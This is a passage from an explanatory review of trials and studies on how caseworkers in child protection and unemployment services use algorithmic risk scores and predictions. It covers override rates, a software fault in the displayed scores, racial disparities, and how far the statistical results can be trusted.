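The researchers varied the assumed benefit and set the minimum score on the harm index to that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. With a benefit of 0.5, a child scoring 1.2 would fall to 0.7, but a child already at the minimum would stay there.

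Children did better on average under the teams with a score than under the rule for any benefit below one standard deviation, and about equally well for larger benefits. The margin of error is too wide to tell the two apart anywhere in the realistic range, so the estimate shows only that the teams were probably not much worse than the rule.

Grimon and Mills describe the estimate as a best case for the rule because the third row assumes that skipping an investigation harms nobody. The fourth row is less favourable to the rule because it subtracts the same amount from every child's harm, although some children had very high values. In the January 2025 version, the highest was 29 standard deviations above the average. Subtracting one from 29 makes little difference, but a timely investigation might have prevented most of that child's injuries. A rule that found such children could therefore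 do better than this estimate.

They also estimated whether the teams should have relied on the score a little more, for instance by investigating every child who scored 20. In the control group, children with this score whose reports the teams closed had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A mandatory investigation might have helped some of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only about 0.1, so there was much less for a mandate to improve. The difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.070 and comes from a small part of the sample. The estimate suggests that a county without a tool has more reason to investigate all its highest-scoring families than a county whose caseworkers already use one well.

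The rule would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than teams did without a score, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm to justify the difference.

### How far to trust the result

The main estimates became weaker as Grimon and Mills revised the paper. In January 2025, they reported a 29 percent fall in injury visits and a harm index effect of −0.061. That analysis used the 3,431 children who entered in the first year of the trial, for whom they had at least eight months of follow-up hospital records. They had not planned this restriction. The February 2026 version uses all 4,681 children and adds substance exposure to the index. Including the children who entered later is closer to the original plan, but it probably dilutes the effect, because some of them had only a few months of follow-up and every family's score became available once the trial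 ended.

Grimon and Mills find that teams with the tool did not shift towards high-scoring families, but an earlier version of their paper reported that these teams investigated fewer such families and more low-scoring ones than teams without it. They now attribute the earlier result to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow meeting where nobody opened the tool, and they exclude those children. The score can't have influenced a meeting where nobody looked at it, so the exclusion is reasonable as long as reports went to that meeting regardless of whether a score was available. However, Grimon and Mills made the exclusion after seeing a result that was hard to explain.

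Grimon and Mills leave out about a third of the 6,852 children who first received a score during the trial. Most were excluded for ordinary reasons, such as having a sibling already in the trial, but others were excluded because of mistakes in the randomisation. The software overwrote some assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. The attempted repair made large groups of siblings with no recorded mother more likely to get a score, which the analysis adjusts for. It also moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group. If every child who switched had suffered the least possible harm, the main effect would shrink to −0.041, with a p-value of 0.101.

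Registering a trial in advance limits researchers' freedom to choose a method because it gives a striking answer. Grimon and Mills registered theirs in the AEA RCT Registry, which economists use for this purpose, in August 2020, before the trial began. Their plan named the main hospital outcomes but not how to combine them. They tried several other combinations, which all pointed to less harm, with p-values mostly between 0.045 and 0.10. *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* reports that they also presented early results halfway through the trial. These choices make the p-value of 0.046 weaker evidence than it would be for a single test fixed in advance.

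Some of the checks are too weak to add much confidence in the result. For about 11 percent of the families who should have had a score, the team looked for one and found none. If the score itself mattered, these children should have gained nothing, and the estimate of +0.020 is consistent with that. But its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.10, which includes the main effect, so the test could easily have given the same result if the score had been irrelevant.

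The claims about race need particular caution. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated about 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of others. With the tool, the figures were about 32 and 30 percent. The apparent change is large, but the county's records identified only 170 children in the whole trial as Black, and fewer still had below-median scores. Race was missing for 29 percent of the children. The effect is no longer statistically significant when Grimon and Mills add hospital records of race, or when they use the method they had registered. They also cannot confirm that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups. The p-value for a narrower gap is 0.546 for Black children and between 0.10 and 0.18 for Hispanic children, girls and families receiving food assistance.

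Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the work on both this tool and Allegheny County's, also helped lead the research programme that supported the trial. Her centre provided the scores and the record of group assignments. Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the work, and Grimon and Mills were independent of the tool's developers. The hospital records came from a separate state association, so the developers had no control over the main outcome.

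### The Douglas County trial

Another trial of a similar tool produced less striking results. Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced its tool as a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre, which Vaithianathan's team runs, developed both tools, but outside researchers were to evaluate how this one affected decisions, according to its methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019). In that evaluation, *Algorithms and Decision-making*, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) reported small effects from the trial, which COVID-19 disrupted. The meetings in which teams rarely changed their minds after seeing a score were part of the same trial.

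The two trials had much in common. Teams made the decisions in both counties, and neither model used the new allegation. These shared features may help a tool work, but they can't explain why one trial found more than the other.

Randomising by day rather than by household tends to make a trial understate what steady use of a score does for a child over a year. In Douglas County, chance determined whether a team had the score on a given day, so a family reported twice might get a score the first time and none the second. Suppose every child is reported twice. If households are randomised, teams see the score at both decisions for one group and at neither for the other, a difference of two decisions. If chance decides afresh each time, children whose team sees the score at the first decision average one and a half decisions with it, and the other children average half a decision, a difference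 of only one. Such a trial can still measure how the score affects the decision made that day.

The teams also opened the score at different times. In Douglas County, they looked at it only after discussing what to do. In the larger county, they looked before the discussion, when the score could still affect which questions they asked. If the score helps by redirecting attention, it can do little after the discussion. Neither trial varied the timing, so this remains a guess, though an agency could test it cheaply.

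The choice of outcome may matter as much. Grimon and Mills found their main effects in hospital records. On the outcomes that child protection agencies record themselves, including investigations, new reports and removals, they found no clear effect either. A researcher with only those records would have concluded that the tool in the larger county did very little. The pandemic is a further complication in Douglas County, because a year-long trial that began in February 2019 would have ended just before schools closed, and teachers who don't see children can't report new injuries.

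The trials may also be consistent with each other. The 95 percent interval for the harm index in the larger county runs from about −0.10 to almost zero, so a small true effect in both places would fit the results.

### Scores for supervisors in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. The trial gave the score to supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score alongside the usual records, foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

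Here the response varied with the score, whereas in the larger Colorado county it did not. The supervisors were making a different decision, about how closely to follow a case and what to provide, and a family's long-term risk may be more relevant to that than to whether a phone call meets the legal standard for an investigation. The fall in later reports is encouraging but ambiguous, because a child in foster care may be safer or may have fewer people around who would report the parents.

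## Experiments on how officials respond to a recommendation

The child protection trials measured what happened to children, but they gave only indirect evidence of how a score changed caseworkers' thinking. Other experiments compare what people believe or choose with and without a prediction or recommendation. When researchers write the cases themselves, they know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it. Most of these experiments record only the choice, so they can't show whether a client would have been better off. An experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg is an exception that also tracked whether jobseekers found work.

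### Predicted unemployment durations in Fribourg

Fribourg's employment service tested a tool that predicted how many days each new jobseeker would need to find work. Caseworkers tended to underestimate how long people would need, and the service hoped that a second opinion would lead them to give earlier help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the results for 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014 and their 86 caseworkers.

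At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and applications, and entered her own estimate of how long the search would take. The software combined her answers with administrative records to make a prediction for every jobseeker, but showed it for only a random half of each caseworker's clients. *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (Arni, 2026), the trial's registry entry, describes a screen with the prediction next to the caseworker's own estimate and a low-to-high risk gauge. The tool did not recommend any action, and the caseworker still decided how often to meet the jobseeker, how many applications to require, and whether to assign a programme or impose a sanction.

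The predictions were poor. They explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' estimates explained 3.3 percent. One reason was that the developers had collected data for only a few months before fitting the model. About 90 percent of the jobseekers in those data were still unemployed, so the developers had to fill in the missing durations from older records.

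Arni and Körtner still count about 60 percent of the predictions as helpful, meaning that they would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction. But a worthless prediction can do just as well. If the estimate, the prediction and the actual duration were three unrelated numbers from the same range, the estimate would fall between the other two a third of the time. In the remaining two thirds of cases, the prediction and the actual duration would be on the same side of the estimate, so the prediction would count as helpful.

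### How far the caseworkers' estimates moved

Caseworkers gave a second estimate at a later meeting, between six weeks and three months after the first, depending on the account. Only 1,174 cases have both estimates, partly because caseworkers gave a second one only for people who were still looking for work. The influence of the prediction can be written as a weighted average:

new estimate = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × prediction.

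A caseworker who ignores the prediction has a λ of 1. Arni and Körtner's results imply a λ of about 0.95. If one client's prediction was 100 days longer than another's, seeing the predictions widened the gap between the caseworker's new estimates by only about five days. The margin of error for the weight on the prediction runs from zero to about 14 percent. The predictions contained so little information that caseworkers were close to right in giving them almost no weight, although they had no way of knowing that.

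*Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015), the official evaluation, examined the direction of the changes instead of their size. Caseworkers raised about a quarter of their estimates for people who registered from October 2013. Compared with a mid-range prediction, seeing one of under 90 days made caseworkers about 15 percentage points less likely to raise their estimate, and seeing one of over 180 days made them about 16 points more likely to do so. So caseworkers did respond to the tool, even if they didn't change their estimates by much.

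### Who got more help

The table shows the effect of displaying the prediction, calculated from Arni and Körtner's regression results. About 18 percent of jobseekers normally had a second meeting within 30 days, and about 12 percent found work within three months.

| Outcome | Prediction of 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | Over 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker's later estimate | −24 days | −6 days | +3 days |
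| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 points | −1.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Assigned to a programme within 90 days | +0.3 points | −0.1 points | −0.7 points |
| Sanctioned within 90 days | +0.2 points | +2.3 points | −1.5 points |
| Found work within 3 months | +6.6 points | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Found work within 12 months | +5.0 points | +2.7 points | −0.8 points |

The service had wanted caseworkers to do more for people who were predicted to be unemployed for a long time. Caseworkers did no more for that group, and instead held earlier meetings with people whose prospects looked good, who also found work sooner. Arni and Körtner write that the tool made people more likely to find a job within both 3 and 12 months, but the 12-month difference is too imprecise to distinguish from chance. They found no sign that the quicker jobs paid less or ended sooner.

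The 3-month result also calls for caution. For each of 11 outcomes, Arni and Körtner tested whether the effect for short or for long predictions differed from the effect for mid-range ones. About one of these 22 comparisons should pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. Two passed, earlier meetings and job-finding within three months, both for short predictions. Earlier meetings could plausibly lead to earlier jobs, which makes the two results more credible. But Arni registered the trial only in June 2026, 12 years after it ended, so no public plan from before the trial singled out these results.

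The results also depend on the period studied. Arni and Schiprowski's evaluation found no significant effect on job-finding among all 5,806 jobseekers in the main phase of the pilot. The gains appear only among people who registered from October 2013. There is good reason to focus on this group, because many caseworkers did not fill in the questionnaire before a training session in September, after which participation settled at about 90 percent. An agency that introduced such a tool without persuading its staff to use it would probably see the weaker result found in the full sample.

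When caseworkers could not see the predictions, people with short predictions were no more likely than others to find work within three months, so the caseworkers were not just picking out people who were easy to place. If the effect is real, the short predictions came true partly because caseworkers saw them. An agency would then overestimate the tool's accuracy if it checked only clients whose caseworkers had seen the predictions.

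### Why caseworkers might favour the easy cases

Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors in Switzerland monitor how quickly an office's clients find work, and many discuss the figures with individual caseworkers. If a client stays unemployed for a year, a caseworker can usually say that it was a hard case, but that excuse is less convincing if the tool had predicted 60 days.

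In their model, a supervisor expects each client to find work within κ times the predicted duration p. If the caseworker expects the search to take b days without extra effort, she has to shorten it by at least

1 − κp/b

to avoid blame. Let κ be 1 and suppose she expects 100 days. A prediction of 120 days requires nothing extra, while a prediction of 80 days requires her to shorten the search by 20 percent. If she expects 300 days, a prediction of 80 would require her to shorten it by 73 percent, and she may decide that it isn't worth trying. The model therefore implies that she will work hardest when the prediction is short and she also expects a short search.

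The data on meetings fit this explanation fairly well. When the tool and the caseworker both expected a search of 90 days or less, showing the prediction made an early second meeting about 13 points more likely. Caseworkers in the control group did not meet such clients sooner, which counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers always prefer easy cases. However, showing a mid-range prediction also made an early meeting about 5 points more likely when the caseworker expected a short search. Arni and Körtner also assume that supervisors looked at the predictions, but did not measure whether they did.

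Other explanations are possible. A caseworker may believe that an extra meeting does the most good for someone who is close to finding a job, but Arni and Körtner had no data on what caseworkers believed. Arni and Schiprowski suggest that caseworkers may have encouraged clients with good predictions or put more pressure on them. Arni and Körtner report that these clients became willing to accept lower wages, which would fit either encouragement or pressure, but the official evaluation found no effect on the lowest wage clients would accept.

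A recommended action could instead protect caseworkers from blame. Arni and Körtner cite work by the economist Alex Albright on American bail decisions, in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation partly because it shielded them if the defendant reoffended. Similarly, a caseworker who is told to "offer intensive support" can point out that she offered it, while one who is told only "60 days" has to explain why a case took longer.

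### Automation bias and selective adherence

At a first meeting in Fribourg, nobody could tell which predictions were wrong. A test for automation bias needs cases in which other evidence already contradicts the advice. In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants predictions of teachers' performance and evidence that contradicted those predictions. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

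In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. But their test only compares two sources of advice, so it can't show that people resist bad advice in general. They would have got the same result if 40 percent of participants had followed a mistaken algorithm and 40 percent a mistaken expert.

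The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was about the same for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

Selective adherence can produce unequal treatment even if the model treats groups equally. Suppose 100 minority families and 100 majority families have the same high score, and the model recommends investigating all of them. If caseworkers follow the recommendation for 80 of the minority families and 60 of the majority families, the minority families face a third more investigations, and an audit of the scores would not detect the difference.

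The third experiment used a similar design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. Officials may be less prone to it than other citizens, perhaps because their work trains them to treat people alike. But the survey took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair drew public attention to discrimination by government algorithms. That could have made the civil servants fairer, or only more careful about how they answered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

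A more direct way to measure automation bias is to count how often people follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this with 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, in a task unrelated to welfare. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

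How often caseworkers reject correct advice or accept incorrect advice depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a caseworker rejects a tenth of its correct recommendations and accepts half of its incorrect ones. She wrongly rejects nine recommendations and wrongly accepts five. These totals make her seem too sceptical, even though she misses half of the tool's errors. A welfare agency should therefore also look separately at the cases in which the advice was wrong.

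### Telling people what the model cannot see

Some Douglas County caseworkers wrongly believed that the score already included criminal records. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested a possible remedy, telling people what the model leaves out, in an online experiment. Prompts about this outside information, which they call "unobservables", changed how participants combined it with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

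A caseworker who is reminded that the model has no data about a grandmother can tell that this information is new, but not how much difference it makes. The reminder could help if the caseworker was giving the grandmother too little weight, but it may lead to an overreaction if the caseworker was already giving her enough.

A prompt can lead to more overrides, and even more correct overrides, without improving decisions overall. Suppose a caseworker without a prompt overrides 10 of 100 recommendations, and 7 of those overrides are right and 3 are wrong. With the prompt she overrides 20, of which 11 are right and 9 are wrong. She corrects four more of the model's errors but makes six more of her own, so her overrides now produce a net gain of two correct decisions instead of four. If both kinds of error are equally serious, a prompt improves decisions overall only when more than half of the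 extra overrides are right. Holstein and colleagues' result gives an agency little reason to assume that they will be.

Training could teach caseworkers whether the model has a fact and how much weight to give it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes interviews in which Allegheny County workers reported few or no opportunities to learn about the county's screening tool or how to work with it. The researchers had begun designing training materials with the workers, including measures of good use of the tool.

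Those measures are hard to choose. In the simplest exercise, screeners would decide on old reports with the model's score in view, then be told whether a court removed the child. They would get quick feedback, but they would learn to predict removals, which the model already does. A screener who closed a report because the family was getting help elsewhere could be marked wrong for a sensible decision.

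### Effects on staff

Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, ran a preregistered trial with a Danish unemployment insurance fund that was introducing an algorithmic tool for counselling newly unemployed clients. They expected the tool to make employees more cynical about change and more tired of change, but found no evidence of either. Further analysis suggested that the average might hide small effects, or differences between newer and longer-serving staff.

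The Fribourg caseworkers viewed their tool less favourably. Many found its predictions implausible, and some saw it as a rival. The questionnaire also added to their existing paperwork, and they largely refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Arni and Schiprowski concluded from their staff survey that caseworkers might well accept a more accurate tool.

### Online participants, surveyed officials and real cases

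Online experiments are good for comparing wordings of a prompt, because researchers can change one sentence and keep everything else the same. But participants usually receive the missing fact as part of the task, so these experiments can't show whether a caseworker would make the effort to find it.

Surveyed officials have experience of the work, but their answers do not affect clients or their own careers. They may also misjudge their own behaviour. The Fribourg caseworkers said the predictions had hardly influenced their decisions, including when to schedule meetings, but their appointment records suggest otherwise.

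Officials handling real cases have limited time, answer to supervisors and will meet their clients again. Researchers using imagined cases would probably not have found that caseworkers held earlier meetings with people who seemed likely to find work anyway. But researchers have less control over real cases. In Fribourg, they had to work with a poor model, missing forms and second estimates that came weeks after the prediction. An agency could avoid this delay by asking caseworkers for a new estimate as soon as they have seen the prediction, before anything else about the case has changed.

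## Overrides in child protection records

Experiments on officials handling real cases are rare, but agencies' records cover thousands of real decisions. Researchers can search them for signs that caseworkers tend to override recommendations that are wrong. However, a record shows what the caseworker decided but usually not whether the recommendation was wrong.

### What an override rate leaves out

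Suppose a tool recommends investigating 100 families, and 80 of the recommendations are correct. One office overrides 30 at random, so on average it rejects 24 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones. A second office also overrides 30, but rejects 14 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 30 percent, although only the second office's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. To tell the offices apart, a researcher needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations each one rejects (30 percent for the first, 80 percent for the second) and what share of the correct ones (30 percent and about 18 percent).

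An agency can't identify bad recommendations from later outcomes alone, because when a report is closed without an investigation, no one can see what the investigation would have led to. Researchers therefore look for accidental differences in what caseworkers see, such as when a software fault makes some scores wrong or a timetable lets only some teams see a score.

The override rate depends on how researchers measure it. In the first version of Allegheny County's tool, the "mandatory screen-in" label applied to removal scores of 18 or more. The figures in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* imply that the county closed 34 percent of the cases with this label. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) puts the share at 21 percent of children. That study covered five more months and used recalculated scores instead of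 the ones shown on screen, which may explain part of the difference.

### When the displayed scores were wrong

Researchers had to recalculate the scores because of a fault in the Allegheny software. After the tool's launch in August 2016, live database queries sometimes returned zero for facts the county had on file, so the model could score a family with a long history as though it had almost none. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

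In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared each displayed score with a corrected score, which the model produces from the right data. They excluded reports without a score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation, leaving 11,802. If screeners had blindly followed the displayed scores, the county would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was correct.

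| Cases | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, corrected score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, corrected score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All cases with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Cases that got the "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners were much better at making up for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among families whose corrected score called for the "mandatory" label, the county investigated about the same share when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared. When the displayed score was too high, the county investigated noticeably fewer families only at the top of the scale. Even there, it investigated most of the families mistakenly labelled "mandatory", although what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

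The investigators' findings support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The investigators didn't see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly, but they could consult the same family history as the screeners.

The study is weaker evidence of how well screeners can spot errors in a model that is working properly. An error here is a gap between the displayed score and the corrected one, and some of these gaps arose only because people's roles in a case changed after the call. The corrected score can also be wrong about a child. Screeners could also open the records containing the facts that the faulty score missed. They made up for the fault without discovering it, probably because they judged the family from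 the records and the call and gave the score limited weight. That would not protect a family whose records are wrong.

The fault also wasn't random. A zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the families whose scores were too low had more on file than others with the same displayed score, and perhaps more alarming calls as well. This may help explain a puzzle in the results. Among cases with a corrected score in the "mandatory" range, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards, which the researchers attribute to the tool. But if these families were equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, the displayed score can't explain the whole rise.

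### Newer and more experienced screeners

Most of the screeners who compensated for the fault had learned to read the records before the score existed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied this question in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. (Hao-Fei Cheng, a different researcher, led the study of racial disparities.) Of the 76 screeners, 11 were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived. Another 16 were junior, with at least 300 reports after its arrival but none before, and 49 were temporary.

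Junior screeners' decisions followed the displayed score more closely. Among reports with similar allegations and family members, each extra point in the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Senior screeners' reports were investigated more often at every score. In the regression, the difference is about 7 percentage points at a score of 10 and 4 at a score of 20.

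These differences don't prove that newer screeners relied more on the tool. They may have considered the same family history that the model uses and independently reached decisions that matched its score. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, which could explain why those cases led to more investigations. The researchers had no good measure of what happened to the children, so they can't say whether following the score closely made decisions better or worse.

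Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. Outside the "mandatory" group, senior screeners were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. The difference was about 15 points for junior screeners and 14 for temporary ones. This is somewhat reassuring for an agency with high staff turnover. However, the junior screeners worked alongside colleagues who had done the job without a score, and the data on the fault end in July 2018, less than two years after the launch. Screeners might compensate less well in an office where nobody remembers working without the tool.

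Cheng and Chouldechova also show that the simple comparison overstates how much screeners corrected. Across all reports, those with scores that were too low led to an investigation 27 percentage points more often than those with correct scores of the same size. The difference fell to 16 points when the researchers accounted for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 when they added the allegations and other details of the report. After adjustment, reports with scores that were too high led to an investigation only 4 points less often. Screeners may worry more about overlooking a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, or an inflated score may be harder to notice than a missing history.

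### Two comparisons of racial gaps

Overrides can also change how an agency treats different groups. Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child whose report scores 15 or more and closes the rest. The table gives the shares for reports where the county could choose whether to investigate.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
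| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screeners before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Screeners with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Automatic rule, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |

Screeners with the tool therefore produced less than half the gap that the rule would have. They did not simply reverse the rule's decisions in one direction. They closed reports that the rule would have investigated for 22.3 percent of Black children and 17.6 percent of white children, and investigated reports that it would have closed for 13.1 percent of Black children and about 19.5 percent of white children. (The paper prints 29.5 percent for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.5.)

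In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the automatic rule a purely theoretical comparison, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. They compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children, and 6 points more likely among reports with the same score. Afterwards, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points and the gap among reports with the same score by 3.1. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

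The two papers' findings are compatible, although one appears to show that the screeners narrowed the gap and the other that the tool did. The gap when screeners used the tool was smaller than it would have been under the rule, and smaller than it had been before the tool. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 70 of every 100 reports about Black children have high scores, compared with 50 of every 100 about white children.

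| Who decides | High-scoring reports investigated | Low-scoring reports investigated | Total, Black children | Total, white children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screeners before the tool | 60% Black, 50% white | 40% Black, 30% white | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Screeners with the tool | 70% of both | 30% of both | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Automatic rule | 100% of both | 0% of both | 70 | 50 | 20 |

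In this example, the tool narrows the gap because screeners start treating families with the same score alike. The rule also treats them alike, but it turns every difference in scores into a difference in investigations, whereas screeners close some high-scoring reports and investigate some low-scoring ones. Real screeners didn't become this even-handed, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between workers after the tool arrived.

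For a county deciding whether to adopt a tool, the comparison over time is more useful, as long as the tool caused the change. Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can be sure it did, because the tool arrived everywhere at once while other policies were also changing. Rittenhouse and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing that investigation rates for Black and white children had moved in parallel before the launch. For removals, they could also use a control group made up of reports that the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. These reports can't serve as a control for screening decisions, because the county investigates all of them. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool, so she has a stake in the result.

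The racial gap in investigation rates can narrow even when a larger share of Black children is investigated. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the share of Black children investigated rose by 9 percentage points after the tool arrived, and the gap closed only because the share of white children rose by more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that the share fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

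A narrower gap isn't necessarily better for children either, because one group may face more danger than another. Rittenhouse and colleagues address this by estimating the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They found that it was 8.8 to 10.5 points before the tool was introduced and shrank afterwards, especially among high-risk reports. They also found fewer needless investigations and fewer missed cases in both groups, judged by later removals, which are an imperfect measure of danger.

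The software fault complicates comparisons between families with the same displayed score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, during the fault, reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than reports about white children with the same displayed score. White families' scores were more often too high, and the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the errors. After the county repaired the fault in February 2019, the difference at the same score was 5.5 percentage points, but it shrank to 0.7 when they also accounted for the allegations and other details. This suggests that screeners weren't reacting to race itself, though it doesn't rule out bias in the allegations, which come from callers.

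### What screeners said about disagreeing with the score

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Many of the overrides they saw depended on the new allegation, which the score left out. In one case, a friend of a mother of four reported that the mother was using drugs and neglecting her children. The score was 11, which the screener considered low. She recommended an investigation anyway because the case combined drugs, young children, untreated dental problems and an earlier report of truancy. She said one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

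Another family scored 20, but the screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve little even if the score was accurate.

Six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. A parent who sees a therapist through public insurance leaves a record with the county, while one who pays privately does not. Correcting for this could narrow the racial gap without anyone intending it, since Black families in the county have more contact with these services on average. One supervisor described the narrower gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". But five screeners said they deliberately considered whether racial bias had affected who got reported.

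The screeners' theory about public services is plausible but could mislead them. The county says that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. Other records, such as those from mental health services, may still raise a score, and some may indicate real danger. A screener who discounts every high score for a family with many records will sometimes ignore good evidence. In interviews for *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, by Kawakami and colleagues, Allegheny workers reported little training on the tool, so they may have had to guess what went into the score.

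Screeners were also assessing something different from what the tool predicted. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was on drugs. They were concerned with the child's safety now, and several thought that removal within two years had little to do with it. This makes it hard to judge whether their overrides were right. By one measure, based on removals within two years and new reports within two months, the automatic rule would have been right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners were right for 46.5 percent. The measure favours the rule because it uses the kinds of events the model was built to predict. It is also unreliable where the screeners' decision differed from the rule's, since nobody knows what would have followed the other decision.

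The interviews took place three to five years after the decisions counted in the statistics, when the county was using a later version of the tool. The researchers also showed the workers charts of the racial gaps before asking what they thought of them. Their answers are good evidence of how these workers thought about the score in 2021, but only suggest why the gap was smaller in 2017.

### The audit and the county's defence

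The automatic rule's racial gap depends on where someone sets the threshold, which illustrates the ACLU audit's point that thresholds are policy decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that a threshold of 15 produced the second-largest gap of any between 10 and 20, although the screeners' gap was smaller than the rule's at every threshold in that range. Skilful overrides don't resolve the audit's objection, because a screener can correct the result for one family but has no say in the threshold that applies to all of them.

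Allegheny County's leaders say the tool helped reduce racial gaps in the cases the county opens. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county has also said that "not using [the AFST] might be unethical because of its accuracy". That accuracy is in predicting removals and new reports, so it doesn't show that screeners make better decisions with the score. The comparison over time tests that more directly.

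The practical disagreement is about how difficult an override should be. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk reports, where the software usually selects an investigation by default. Cheng and colleagues warn that such defaults may discourage useful disagreement. The default may both narrow the gap and discourage useful disagreement. To find out, the county could require a supervisor's approval to close a random half of high-scoring reports, let screeners close the others themselves, and compare the decisions.

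### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where teams of caseworkers review reports together. The county introduced a score in December 2021, but teams could see it only in morning meetings because of a limitation in the county's case management system. If similar reports reached similar teams in the morning and the afternoon, the afternoon meetings would show what teams did without the score.

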